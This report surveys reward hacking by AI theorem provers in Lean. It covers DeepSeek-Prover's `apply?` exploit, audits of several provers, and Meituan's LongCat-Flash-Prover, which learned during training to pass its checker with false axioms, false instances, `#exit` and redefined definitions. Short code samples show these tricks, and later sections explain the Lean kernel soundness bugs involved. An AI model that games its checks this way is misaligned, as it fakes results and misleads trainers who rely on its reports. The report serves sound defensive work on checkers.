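DeepSeek has not shown when the model learned the trick, but expert iteration is a likely source. The trick appeared in the mode without reasoning, which DeepSeek trained with expert iteration. In each round, the model attempted the problems it had not solved in earlier rounds. As the provable problems drop out, a growing share of the rest are false or too hard for the model, and a fake proof may be the only kind that can pass on those. A few fake proofs in the training data could be enough to teach the model the trick.

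`Cardinal.toNat` was irrelevant to the problems, which is the best evidence that training rewarded the trick. In most proofs, `apply?` alone would have triggered the warning, so using it was rewarded only when the proof also contained something that introduced a universe level. *LeanTree* (2025) suggests that the small model beat the large one on some problems because only the small model had learned to exploit `apply?`.

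### "No errors" and the list of axioms

The false proofs passed most of the usual checks. *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* (Rute, 2025) notes that neither compiling the file nor running lean4checker would have exposed them. Lean4checker replays stored theorems through the kernel, and here there was no stored theorem to replay. The command `#print axioms` would have exposed them, because in Lean 4.9.0 it gives an error that the theorem doesn't exist, rather than listing `sorryAx`. AlphaProof's final check, which inspects the axioms behind every finished proof, would also have rejected them.

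The symptoms depend on the version of Lean. From version 4.13 on, Lean stores the theorem with its gap and shows the warning. In version 4.19, Zhu found a separate bug in `#print axioms` that made it report that a "proof" of False depended on no axioms.

| Case | Errors when compiling | Result of `#print axioms` |
|---|---|---|
| Lean 4.9.0, `apply?` with a stray universe level | none | theorem doesn't exist |
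| Lean 4.15.0, same proof | none, but a warning | lists `sorryAx` |
| Lean 4.19.0, `sorry` with a stray universe level | reports an error | lists no axioms |

A trainer who checked only that the proof compiled would have accepted it in Lean 4.9.0, and a trainer who checked only the axiom list would have accepted the one in Lean 4.19.0. "No errors" means only that Lean printed no errors while processing the file, and a message can get lost. The axiom list is better evidence because it describes the theorem that Lean stored, but the code that produces the list is outside the kernel and can also have bugs.

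Other signs of success can mislead. In September 2025, Andreas Gittis reported that a prover he was training had reached 99.83% on miniF2F, but every proof relied on the same bug. Lean's display showed no goals left, which was enough for the model to earn its reward, but the kernel rejected the finished term with a type error. A year later, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), from the security company Trail of Bits, showed that Lean's editor could be made to put its blue check marks beside a meaningless proof. That bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1.

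DeepSeek had published 439 miniF2F solutions, and when users ran `#print axioms` on them, only the `apply?` proof turned out to be false. One other proof was slow to check and needed about 18 gigabytes of memory, but it passed. *ProofGate*, a 2026 audit of 635 miniF2F proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover, found no use of `sorry`. Results differed on PutnamBench, which is much harder.

### The 2026 audit

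In August 2026 Bodla and Yang published an audit of three provers: DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and a 7B version of Kimina-Prover. They ran each one on miniF2F, PutnamBench and two physics benchmarks, added `#print axioms` to every proof that compiled, and recompiled it. They removed a proof from the count if its theorem depended on `sorryAx`.

They generated proofs in two ways. In whole-proof sampling, the model writes a fixed number of separate proofs. In their tree search, a model proposes intermediate steps in English, writes complete proofs based on them, and scores the steps. The search then puts more attempts into branches where the proofs compile or the steps score well. For DeepSeek's model on the 659 problems of PutnamBench, the results were:

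| Method and attempts per problem | Solved before audit | Solved after audit | Invalid share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-proof sampling, 32 | 13 | 9 | 31% |
| Whole-proof sampling, 128 | 18 | 10 | 44% |
| Tree search, 32 | 27 | 16 | 41% |
| Tree search, 128 | 44 | 25 | 43% |

One of the removed proofs is for a 1997 problem about towers of 2s, which run 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and so on, each being 2 raised to the power of the one before. The task is to show that for every n from 2 up, the nth tower and the one before it leave the same remainder when divided by n. For n = 3 the towers are 16 and 4, which both leave 1. The model set up a proof by induction with a sound base case. The whole difficulty is in the inductive step, which has to get from a fact about division by k to one about division by k + 1. Here the proof runs a series of automatic tactics, each wrapped in `try` so that Lean ignores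 a failure, and falls back on `apply?`. The rest of the proof only uses the result of this step. When Bodla and Yang deleted the `apply?`, the proof no longer compiled.

Bodla and Yang attribute such passes to the bug from Lean 4.9.0, which they say persists in the version they used, 4.15.0. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier tests. When Morrison ran the three-line example in Lean 4.15.0, the warning appeared. The Kimina Lean Server, which Bodla and Yang used to check proofs, had also flagged one of DeepSeek's false proofs in May 2025 for using `sorry`. And the proof about towers contains no cardinals or other stray universe levels. More likely, their pipeline searched the text of each proof for the word `sorry` and ignored Lean's warning. If so, the gap they found was in their own checking code, and upgrading Lean would not have closed it.

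### Did search increase the cheating?

Tree search more than doubled the number of false solutions, from 4 to 11 at 32 attempts and from 8 to 19 at 128, but it also found more real ones. At 128 attempts, real solutions rose by a factor of 2.5 and false ones by 2.4, so the share of false solutions hardly changed. At 32 attempts, the share was 41% with search, ten points higher than with whole-proof sampling, but the counts are small. Whole-proof sampling produced 13 solutions, four of them false, and a 41% share would have meant about five.

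Search could encourage cheating because it favours branches whose proofs compile. If a step happens to lead the model to `apply?`, the search makes further attempts from that step. This effect lasts only for the problem at hand, since the search doesn't change the model's weights. Bodla and Yang decline to attribute the counts to the search procedure, rightly, because they had only one run per condition on PutnamBench. Settling the question would require repeating the runs and measuring how often individual attempts are false, since these figures count solved problems, not attempts.

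The number of attempts may matter more. With whole-proof sampling, going from 32 to 128 attempts added five solutions, four of them false. With search, the same increase added 17, eight of them false. When a model has a trick that sometimes works, more attempts at a problem it can't solve mostly give the trick more chances to work.

False proofs also distorted the comparison between methods. At 32 attempts, tree search led whole-proof sampling by 14 problems before the audit and by 7 afterwards.

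The audit found no proof by Goedel-Prover-V2-8B or Kimina-Prover that depended on `sorryAx`, on any benchmark. Their developers had also used Lean's verdicts as a training reward, so this kind of reward doesn't inevitably produce the trick. None of the accepted proofs by DeepSeek's model used it on miniF2F or in physics either. On one physics benchmark, the model wrote the suspicious pattern for one problem out of 200, and none of those attempts compiled. Bodla and Yang suspect that it lacked the knowledge of formal physics needed to write the surrounding proof.

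### What an axiom audit can't detect

An audit that checks only for `sorryAx` misses other axioms. The tactic `native_decide` proves a statement by running compiled code and accepting the result through an additional axiom, so an error in the compiler can make a false statement provable. Bodla and Yang removed only proofs that depended on `sorryAx`. A stricter audit rejects any proof that depends on an axiom other than the three standard ones.

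A clean axiom list doesn't show that the model proved the right theorem. Rute gives a two-line file that redefines addition as multiplication and then proves "1 + 0 = 0" with no suspicious axioms. The list also can't reveal a mistranslated problem or a kernel error, such as the one that version 4.32.1 fixed, according to Lean's release notes (2026).

Tools that compare the stored theorem with a trusted copy of the statement cover more of these cases. One of them, SafeVerify, also allows only the standard axioms. When its author adapted it to Lean 4.9.0 and ran it on DeepSeek's miniF2F solutions, it rejected the `apply?` proof because the theorem was missing from the submission. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) states that Lean's own comparator does not address the `apply?` bug. That seems too pessimistic, since comparator also has to find the theorem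 before comparing it.

They recommend using the strictest available verification in the reward itself. This is sound advice because an audit after training can correct a benchmark score, but by then the model has already learned from the false proofs. LeanTree bans `apply?` by default, a simpler precaution that blocks only this trick. The prover in *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) may leave `sorry` in its drafts to see which goals remain, but its final submission must pass SafeVerify.

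## LongCat-Flash-Prover: cheating that emerged during training

The Chinese food delivery company Meituan noticed its prover cheating during training, whereas Lean users found DeepSeek's false proofs only after that company had released its model. Meituan repaired the reward and continued training. It then compared the model trained on the repaired reward with the one that had kept cheating, which makes this the best documented case of reward hacking against Lean. Meituan published the account in March in *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Wang, Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

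### The training run

The model has 560 billion parameters, of which about 27 billion are active for each token. It learned to translate problems into Lean, prove formal statements, and write sketches. A sketch proves the main theorem from helper lemmas that still end in `sorry`, and the model fills in their proofs afterwards.

The model can call Lean while it works on a problem, read the errors and try again. In one published example, it had to show that a certain sequence equals n! + 2ⁿ. Its first attempt took the factorial of an integer where the library requires a natural number, so Lean rejected it and then accepted a corrected version.

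Meituan first trained the model with several rounds of expert iteration, then with reinforcement learning using a variant of GRPO. The variant ignores tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the software that generates the attempts and the software that updates the model. This keeps a large run stable but does not check whether a proof is genuine.

The cheating depended on the reward. At first, a proof passed if it compiled on a server running Lean 4.15 and still contained the target theorem. The model could edit everything else in the file. It could import modules, open namespaces, and add lemmas, definitions and instances, because long proofs need these.

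Around step 80, the pass rate on the training problems rose sharply. Real progress in proving is usually slower, since a technique that helps with inequalities does little for combinatorics. But a false axiom proves every theorem, so a model that learns to add one can improve on all its problems at once. GRPO speeds this up because it gives the most weight to a passing attempt when all the other attempts at a hard problem fail. Access to Lean probably helped too, because the model could try a trick, see that the compiler reported success, and submit it.

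Meituan investigated the jump and found that the model was exploiting weaknesses in the open-source evaluation code the company had been using. Meituan wrote a stricter check, added it to the reward and resumed training from step 80, and the jump did not recur.

### Nine ways to cheat

Wang and colleagues sort the cheating into nine patterns and illustrate them on a problem from the 2025 Putnam competition. The task is to show that if S is a nonempty set of positive integers, and every positive divisor of 2025ⁿ − 15ⁿ is in S whenever n is in S, then S contains all the positive integers.

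The tricks are easier to follow on shorter statements. Here is a false axiom at work:

```
axiom cheat : False                        -- accepted without proof
theorem target : 2 + 2 = 5 := cheat.elim   -- anything follows from False
```

Another trick changes the meaning of a symbol:

```
local instance : Dvd ℕ := ⟨fun _ _ => True⟩   -- everything divides everything
theorem target : (5 : ℕ) ∣ 7 := trivial
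```

The symbol ∣ means "divides", but Lean looks up the definition of divisibility for each type of number in a declaration called an instance. The first line supplies a false instance. On the Putnam problem, this makes every positive integer a divisor of 2025ⁿ − 15ⁿ, so if S contains any n, it contains every positive integer. The text of the theorem stays as the trainer wrote it.

The third example proves nothing at all:

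```
#exit                                -- Lean stops reading here
theorem target : 2 + 2 = 5 := rfl
```

Lean reports no errors because it never reaches the theorem. A check that looks for the theorem's text still finds it in the file.

The table sorts all nine patterns by which of the four conditions from the first section they break.

| Condition | Patterns that break it |
|---|---|
| The kernel accepts only valid derivations | circular arguments in definitions marked `unsafe` or `partial` |
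| The proof has no gap and no extra axiom | a new `axiom` or `opaque` declaration |
| The submission proves the theorem that the trainer set | a trivial theorem under the same name; `#exit`; extra premises added with `variable`; a redefined background concept; a false instance; an altered definition from the problem; new notation or macros |
| The theorem says what its author meant | none |

In Meituan's example of the circular arguments, the main result and a helper cite each other. Lean normally rejects such a loop, since it could prove anything, but `unsafe` lifts this rule for people writing programs. Lean marks the result as unsafe and doesn't let ordinary theorems use it, so the mistake is counting it as a proof, and the kernel is not really at fault.

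Macros are also hard to classify. They usually change what the statement means, but Wang and colleagues note that they can suppress kernel errors too, which would violate the first condition.

Seven of the nine patterns let the model avoid proving the assigned theorem, although the original reward included a check against this. The check covered the theorem but not the definitions it depends on. For example, if a problem defines a number `year` as 2025, the model can redefine it as 15. The difference in the Putnam problem then becomes 15ⁿ − 15ⁿ, or zero, which every positive integer divides.

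An axiom audit would catch the false axiom but not the false instance, since the proof that 5 divides 7 uses no axioms. Lean ignores everything after `#exit`, including the audit command, so a trainer who puts the command at the end of the file has to treat missing output as a failure.

### The test on 1,024 problems

To measure the damage, Meituan had two models write proofs for 1,024 training problems. One came from step 100 of the original run and the other from step 96 of the repaired run.

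| Check passed | Cheating model | Repaired model |
|---|---|---|
| Compiles | 1,003 (97.9%) | 715 (69.8%) |
| Also keeps the target theorem | 999 (97.6%) | 702 (68.6%) |
| Also passes the new syntax-tree check | 286 (27.9%) | 499 (48.7%) |

The cheating model had almost solved its training set by the original standard, but the new check rejected 713 of the 999 proofs that had met that standard. Only four of the model's compiling proofs changed the target theorem, as one would expect after training against a check for only that kind of cheating.

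The repaired model produced 213 more proofs that passed every check. This doesn't show that cheating destroyed any ability to prove theorems, because the cheating model may still have been able to solve many of these problems without cheating but had no training incentive to. Wang and colleagues also give no matching figures for the model at step 80, so some of the difference could come from what the repaired model learned in its 16 further steps.

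The repaired model still loses 20 points at the last check, where 203 of its proofs fail. Wang and colleagues don't say why these proofs fail, but some are probably leftover cheating. The run resumed from step 80, when the surge had already begun, so the model had already learned at least some of the tricks. GRPO is also slow to remove cheating on problems that the model can't solve, because a group in which every attempt fails has no effect on training. Meituan limited this effect by choosing training problems that the model could solve on some attempts.

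Other rejected proofs may be genuine, because the new check compares syntax strictly and could reject a proof for adding notation or an instance that has no effect on the theorem. The share of the repaired model's answers that are genuine proofs could therefore be anywhere from 48.7% to 68.6%.

False alarms can't explain most of the cheating model's rejections. If the other 203 rejections were all false alarms, the check would wrongly reject 29% of honest proofs. At that rate, the cheating model's 286 accepted proofs would imply about 400 honest ones, still leaving around 600 fakes among the 999.

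Running Comparator, the Lean tool introduced in the first section, on the 203 rejected proofs would separate most of the false alarms from the cheating, because it does not reject a proof for containing harmless helpers.

### Why trainers can't just ban helpers

Letting the model write only the proof of the target theorem would block most of the nine patterns, but it would also rule out the method this model uses to prove hard theorems.

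Meituan tested the trained model with a budget of 32 attempts per problem. It solved 10.4% of PutnamBench when it wrote whole proofs and could call Lean, and 28.9% when it wrote sketches with helper lemmas. On the easier miniF2F, the rate rose only from 90.2% to 93.9%. Other provers have since done much better, but the comparison shows how much a prover can gain from splitting up a hard problem.

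A sketch for a 1969 Putnam problem illustrates this. The task is to prove that if 24 divides n + 1, it also divides the sum of the divisors of n. Four helper lemmas show that n leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 7 when divided by 8, and that the sum of the divisors is therefore a multiple of both 3 and 8. The main proof then takes a few lines.

A model can also fake a sketch by adding a helper lemma that is false or merely restates the theorem, which makes the rest of the sketch trivial. Such a sketch could enter Meituan's training data, because Meituan kept any sketch that compiled, stated the right theorem and had only `sorry` gaps left. The trick fails later, when the model has to prove the lemma, but by then the sketch is already in the training data. In its tree search prompt, Meituan tells the model never to use false lemmas to reach a contradiction and to avoid lemmas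 that just rearrange the target, but nothing enforces these instructions at the sketching stage.

Banning the `axiom` keyword outright would break LongCat-Flash-Prover's tree search, which has a legitimate use for it. To save space, Meituan shows the model its finished lemmas as axioms, without their proofs.

A good check would block additions that affect the statement and allow the rest. A new definition that the statement depends on can completely change which theorem the model has proved, but one that appears only inside the proof can't.

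### Scanning, parsing and comparing

The simplest defence is to search the submitted text for forbidden words such as `axiom`, `unsafe` and `#exit`. This takes almost no effort and is sometimes the practical choice. *SafeVerify*, the documentation for a checker listed in Reservoir, Lean's package index, suggests scanning the source for `implemented_by` and `extern`. These keywords make Lean run other code in place of a definition, and they are hard to detect after compilation.

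A text search for forbidden keywords fails when a file gets the same effect without them. DeepSeek's use of `apply?` left a gap in a proof without the word `sorry`, and a file can define a macro that declares an axiom without the word `axiom`. The axiom may also be in another file. Ammanamanchi and colleagues advise benchmark designers to forbid axioms in imported modules as well as in the problem files.

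Meituan's new check parses the file into a syntax tree, which shows each declaration and its structure. The check can then distinguish a real axiom from the word "axiom" in a comment, and compare the problem's original declarations with those in the submission.

A syntax tree still describes only what the model wrote, before Lean interprets it. The tree for `5 ∣ 7` is the same whichever instance Lean uses. To stop that trick, the check has to reject added instances, including harmless ones, or determine which instances affect the statement. The check also depends on its author having thought of each trick. None of the nine patterns covers `native_decide`, and Meituan's own sketch for the 1969 problem uses that tactic to show that the least common multiple of 8 and 3 is 24. That claim is true, but compiler bugs have let people prove false claims with `native_decide`.

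Comparator and SafeVerify instead compare a trusted copy of the statement with the theorem that Lean stored. In the stored theorem, the elaborator has filled in everything left implicit in the source, including the instance that gives ∣ its meaning. According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool's documentation, comparator checks that every declaration used in the statement is the same in both versions. The false instance, a `year` of 15 and an extra premise therefore all cause mismatches. If `#exit` has hidden the theorem, there is no stored theorem to match. The comparison ignores helpers that appear only in the proof, so the model can add any number of them.

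SafeVerify makes a similar comparison and also rejects a definition where the trusted file has a theorem, which rules out Meituan's circular example. But if the trusted file leaves a definition for the model to fill in, SafeVerify also lets the model rewrite the body of any other definition that depends on it, even a complete one.

The trainer also has to protect the file containing the trusted statement, because a Lean file can run programs while it compiles, and a malicious submission could overwrite the statement before the comparison begins. Comparator's sandbox guards against this, but its guarantee holds only if nobody has already compiled the submission outside a sandbox. LongCat-Flash-Prover compiles its own drafts as it works, so the trainer of a model like it should keep the trusted statement somewhere the model can't write.

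LeanEval does this by copying only the entrant's own proof files into a fresh workspace. Entrants can add any number of helper files, but Reservoir lists the statement, the configuration and the file connecting the proof to the statement among the files they should not edit. Axiom Prover's results on LeanEval show that very long proofs can pass such a check.

### Problems that ask for an answer

A trusted statement gives less protection if the model has to fill in part of it. Suppose a trainer wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, and asks the model to supply a proposition P and prove that P is equivalent to the hypothesis. The trainer expects P to be "true" or "false", but the model can choose the hypothesis itself as P and prove the equivalence in one line. According to Reservoir, comparator accepts this kind of answer, and a person or another program must always review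 such solutions.

In Meituan's Putnam example, the formal statement contains the answer, so the model can't use this trick. That makes the problem safer to use as a reward, but the model doesn't have to find the answer.

### Speed, and how to notice cheating

Comparator was slow when its developer, Henrik Böving, described it in October 2025 in the discussion *FRO's new verifier* (Rute, 2025). (The FRO is the non-profit that develops Lean.) One check took about 20 seconds on a single processor core, and Böving guessed that training would need checks to take a second or less. Jannis Limperg pointed out that expensive AI chips sit idle until each check finishes.

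The delay looks manageable if only proofs that compile go through the full check. In Meituan's test of the repaired model, that would mean 715 checks, which would take about four hours of processor time, or around a minute spread over 256 cores. Böving also described a shortcut in which the checker takes Mathlib's theorems as given and examines only the new proof. He didn't want it in the official tool, because a pass from that tool should always mean the same thing.

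Developers have begun to combine fast and slow checks. Axiom Math's documentation describes its *comparator* tool as a slower, more thorough version of the company's standard proof check. Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026) describes a prover trained in two settings. In one, the model submits a proof and succeeds if the proof compiles. In the other, the model edits files and runs commands, and Mistral uses its own version of SafeVerify to check the final result against a list of target theorems. The stricter check belongs in the second setting because a model that can edit files has many more ways to cheat.

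Rute had warned that without a fast and strict checker, developers would train models to exploit Lean's outer layers without noticing. Meituan noticed only because the pass rate jumped. The trick that DeepSeek's 7B model learned worked on few problems and would hardly have shown up in a training curve.

In *A more robust RL pipeline?* (May 2025), SafeVerify's developer, who posts as GasStationManager, had proposed a more reliable way to detect a faulty checker by planting false theorems among the training problems. If one of them passes, the checker must be faulty. This would probably have exposed the false axioms in Meituan's run very quickly, since they make false statements as easy to prove as true ones.

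Planted theorems have weaknesses as well. Rute doubted that a language model would try to prove a blatantly false statement, so the planted ones would have to be subtly false. GasStationManager worried that discarding the models caught this way might leave the ones that had learned to avoid planted theorems.

The two also disagreed about how much a better checker would help. GasStationManager expected a constant arms race, because reinforcement learning rewards a model for finding any flaw that remains. Rute thought that a small, carefully inspected checker would prevent most of the cheating. Meituan's nine patterns mostly support Rute. None of them requires a bug in the kernel, and comparing the theorem with a trusted statement and checking which axioms the proof uses should stop nearly all of them. But GasStationManager was right that a standard training run doesn't reveal when the checker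 fails, so a flaw can go unnoticed and unrepaired.

A second AI model could also look for cheating by reading the proofs. In May 2025 GasStationManager gave DeepSeek's false `apply?` proof to OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and both flagged the faulty line. But both also rejected a valid proof that exactly 11 numbers below 1,000 have three divisors, because they couldn't follow its compressed tactics. Newer models would presumably do better, but a model that rejects valid proofs is more useful for choosing which proofs to investigate than for setting the reward.

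Evidence about cheating in other provers is incomplete, partly because most audits look for only one trick. Bodla and Yang's search for `sorryAx`, for example, could not have detected a false instance. When GasStationManager ran SafeVerify on Kimina-Prover's published miniF2F solutions, 11 failed because they used `native_decide`. In the one that GasStationManager describes, the tactic only counted the elements of a small set, which looks like a harmless shortcut rather than cheating.

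## The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture: errors in the checker itself

The tricks described so far work even if Lean's kernel has no faults. In July 2026, however, the kernel accepted an invalid proof, and so did a second, independently written checker.

The Collatz conjecture, which is nearly a century old, says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and otherwise multiply it by three and add one. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. De Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) reports that on 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, written with the help of AI. It contained no `sorry`, and both Lean and nanoda, Chris Bailey's Rust kernel, accepted it.

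On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False. This showed that the trick did not depend on the Collatz conjecture and could prove any statement. Lean's developers posted a fix one hour after his report, and Lean 4.32.2 came out the same day.

Kumar's disproof was a stunt. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes it as a cheeky part of his company's launch. The company uses a rival proof checker that he co-wrote. Anyone who reviewed the disproof, including Claude, could find the cheat.

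Nanoda accepted the proof because of an unrelated bug. It did check the spot that the official kernel skipped, but it failed to verify a type name in projections, the expressions that pick one field out of a structure. Jeremy Chen had reported this bug, and nanoda had a fix a week before Gopinathan's report, but the version that accepted the disproof predated the fix. The disproof exploited both bugs by filling the spot that the official kernel skipped with an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Breitner attributes the timing to models having just become strong enough to find such bugs.

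### An argument the kernel never checked

The fault was in the kernel's code for inductive types. People define an inductive type by listing its constructors, which are the ways to build its members. Here is a harmless example:

```
inductive Tagged (n : Nat) (α : Type) where
  | mk : α → Tagged n α            -- the contents use α but not n

inductive Tree where
  | leaf : Tree
  | node : Tagged 3 Tree → Tree    -- Tree occurs inside another type
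```

A member of `Tagged n α` is a box that holds something of type α and is labelled with the number n. The label is a phantom parameter, because nothing in the box depends on it. `Tree` is a nested inductive type, because its definition uses `Tree` inside another type, `Tagged`.

The kernel removes nesting by generating an auxiliary type to replace `Tagged 3 Tree` and checking it together with `Tree`. The auxiliary type doesn't need the label 3, so it omits it, and before the fix the kernel never checked that the label was a number. An attacker could put an expression of the wrong type there and use it to make the kernel accept a proof of False.

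Typing such a definition into a Lean file produces an error, because the elaborator does check the argument. The attack therefore needs a metaprogram, which is code that runs inside Lean during compilation and can send a declaration straight to the kernel.

De Moura classes this as an implementation bug, not a hole in Lean's theory. Lean's rules require every argument to have the right type, but the kernel's code failed to enforce this. Results about the logic itself support him. *Lean4Lean* (2024) cites Mario Carneiro's 2019 proof that Lean's logic is consistent if the standard axioms of set theory (ZFC) are consistent with any finite number of inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes too large for ZFC to prove that they exist. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) prove a closer match for statements about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers. Lean's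 type theory proves such a statement exactly when ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals does. The Collatz conjecture is such a statement, so if there were a genuine Lean disproof, that set theory would disprove it too.

Lean's theory is harder to separate from its code than this suggests. Thomas, a Lean metaprogrammer who co-wrote the LessWrong post, would like Lean to have a type theory that someone could write down, instead of one defined by whatever the kernel accepts. He points out that nested inductive types are still being researched.

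### What the bug would be worth to a policy

A policy that learned this trick could "prove" every training problem. Its proofs would have no gaps and no extra axioms, and would match the trainer's statement exactly. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that the exploit works even against comparator, which relies on the kernel for the final check.

Patrick Hulin found an earlier, less serious bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's developers fixed it on 22 July. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), an attacker could use it only from a metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel, so it didn't affect comparator. But many training loops just compile the submission, which runs the policy's metaprograms in the same process as the kernel.

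A policy is unlikely to find the Collatz exploit by trial and error. Meituan's model could cheat with a line or two of Lean, but this exploit requires a malformed definition, a metaprogram to deliver it and a way to turn the result into a proof of False. An attempt that gets only some of these right gets no reward. The greater danger is that a policy has learned the exploit before reinforcement learning starts, because the bug report is public and could end up in a model's training data. Trainers also tend to stay on old versions of Lean (DeepSeek used 4.9.0 and Meituan 4.15), so a documented bug can remain usable in training long after it is fixed.

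Some Lean users suggested removing or restricting metaprogramming. De Moura calls this misguided, because the elaborator is untrusted by design and the kernel has to reject bad declarations by itself. An attacker could also bypass the elaborator by writing compiled files directly or changing the computer's memory. He is right about Lean as a whole, since mathematicians rely on metaprograms for their notation and tactics. But a trainer can forbid metaprograms with little loss, because a policy can write long proofs with many helper lemmas without them. Such a ban would have prevented a policy from exploiting this bug. It has to cover tactics that run arbitrary code, and it would not stop every attack, because some exploits don't need metaprograms.

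The LessWrong post includes a $256 bet by Max, a formal methods researcher. Max bets that within a year someone will post an AI-written Lean proof that passes comparator but has a flaw that experienced Lean users will need at least 48 hours to find. Either a bug or a subtly wrong statement would count. Max reasons that reinforcement learning consistently produces models that cheat.

Thomas disagrees. He expects more bugs and more cheating, but thinks exploits break easily. For example, if someone writes the malformed Collatz definition back out as ordinary source code, Lean immediately reports an error. His argument depends partly on experts taking an interest in a surprising result, and nobody looks that closely at each of the thousands of proofs in a training run. But a trainer could automate the test he describes and run it on every proof that earns a reward.

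Breitner says that what looked like sneaky AI agents turned out to be publicity stunts. Max is less sure and suggests that some of the kernel bugs OpenAI reported may have surfaced when a model cheated in training. De Moura writes that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped Lean's developers with an AI specialized in cybersecurity, which suggests a deliberate search for bugs.

### Do second checkers catch anything?

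Selsam's search found further programming mistakes in the kernel, which Lean's developers fixed in six changes. Again, attackers could reach these bugs only through metaprogramming. De Moura published a second postmortem on 24 August, about the wider hunt for soundness bugs (errors that let a checker accept an invalid proof).

*Lean4Lean* states that nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version, during its entire release history. Lean 4 kept that kernel but added features for speed, such as arithmetic on very large numbers. The added code left more room for mistakes, but AI probably explains more of the sudden cluster of discoveries in 2026, since Breitner also reports a spike of bugs in the other Lean checkers and in other proof assistants.

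Paulson doubts that stored proofs and second checkers add much. He compares them to a spare car that a driver tows everywhere in case of a breakdown, only to find when the breakdown comes that the spare doesn't start either.

Paulson's deeper complaint is that Lean's kernel handles inductive types itself, so a mistake there can allow a proof of False. Isabelle's kernel has no rule for inductive types. Code outside the kernel constructs each one from simpler principles, by turning the definition into an operation on sets and taking the smallest set that the operation leaves unchanged. A mistake in that code can make a definition fail, but it can't produce a false theorem, because every theorem still has to come from the kernel's basic rules. Paulson says that Rocq has had several soundness bugs for a similar reason, in its kernel's treatment of recursive functions and pattern matching.

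Two days after Paulson's post, de Moura reported that nanoda caught all the kernel bugs from Selsam's search. Paulson had said he had never seen this kind of case, but it is weaker than it may sound, because the AI found the bugs and nanoda only rejected proofs that exploited them. Nanoda did not expose a false theorem that anyone had relied on. Still, a trainer who had required nanoda's approval would have been safe from all of these bugs. The Collatz proof also needed two separate bugs, and the up-to-date nanoda did not have the second one.

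A second checker helps less if the policy is trained against it. When the reward requires two kernels to accept a proof, exploiting only one brings no reward, but training still rewards a false proof that gets past both, as the Collatz disproof did. A trainer could use one kernel for the reward and keep the other for audits, so that training never favours proofs that exploit the second. The best arrangement may be three kernels, with two for the reward and one for audits.

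Isabelle has had soundness errors too. Paulson writes that there have been few, though more than in the related systems HOL Light and HOL4, and "definitely far fewer than certain other systems." For anyone mainly concerned with soundness, he recommends HOL Light, HOL4 or Candle, the verified version of HOL Light that Kumar co-wrote. Paulson helped create Isabelle and gives no counts, but his explanation for its record is convincing, since a smaller set of rules leaves fewer places for a fatal mistake. The comparison is still not quite fair to Lean, the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians, which has probably had far more AI-assisted scrutiny.

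### A kernel with a proof of its own

Lean's developers responded first with more testing and then with kernels that have correctness proofs. They added the Collatz exploit to the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test suite that now covers 36 Lean checkers, and made nanoda run by default on comparator's public website. In October, Lean gained a command, `lake check`, that exports a development and rechecks it in a sandbox with a stripped-down version of the official kernel. The `--paranoid` option also runs the four additional kernels and a build of the official kernel that stops when it detects corrupted memory instead of silently giving a wrong answer.

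The four additional kernels provide fewer than four independent checks. Lean4lean follows the official kernel's code so closely that it had the same Collatz bug, and the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that it's "not really an independent implementation". Con-ron is a Rust translation of con-leche. Nanoda and con-leche add the most protection, nanoda because its code is independent and con-leche because of its proof.

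Breitner began his first attempt at a more trustworthy checker on 30 July. He asked Claude to modify nanoda so that it would justify each step it took in set theory. For instance, if the checker simplified one expression to another, it also had to prove that both stood for the same set. This worked on a sizeable part of Mathlib but was too slow for practical use.

One by-product was a tool that builds any of Lean's inductive types from five basic ones and proves that the results behave correctly. This approach is very close to what Paulson recommends.

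Con-leche avoids the work of justifying each step because a single proof shows that the whole program is correct. According to de Moura, Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof relies on a set-theoretic model in which each type corresponds to a set and each term to a member of its type's set. A proof of False would have to be a member of the set for False, which is empty, so con-leche can't accept one.

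The guarantee depends on the consistency of set theory, an assumption that worries few mathematicians. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that Lean can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

Con-leche also depends on the official Lean kernel, which checked its proof, and this looks circular. An undiscovered bug in that kernel could in principle mean the proof is wrong, but only if the proof relies on the bug, by accident or by Claude's design. Other kernels can recheck the proof.

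Con-ron, a translation of con-leche, guards against faults in con-leche's compiler. Breitner made it with AI and used the verification tool Aeneas to prove that it follows con-leche's checking algorithm. De Moura expects a third verified kernel soon, because Carneiro's team is close to finishing a correctness proof for lean4lean. De Moura says this proof would have exposed the Collatz bug when it reached inductive types.

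### What `native_decide` adds to the trusted code

All of this work protects the kernel, but a proof can depend on much more than the kernel. The kernel can run a long calculation one logical step at a time, but this is slow. People use `native_decide` to run the calculation as compiled code, which is much faster. The proof then also relies on the compiler, the runtime and any hand-written fast code that Lean uses in place of a function's definition.

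The false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem from September 2026 exploited a mismatch between a definition and its compiled code. Trail of Bits used GPT-5.6 to find the mismatch in Lean's function for extracting part of a string. When the requested byte is at an extremely large position, the definition returns the empty string, but the compiled code returned the entire original string. An ordinary proof shows that the result is empty, while `native_decide` showed that the same result was a phrase about a marvellous proof. Together, these results imply that an empty string equals a non-empty one. Any statement follows from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

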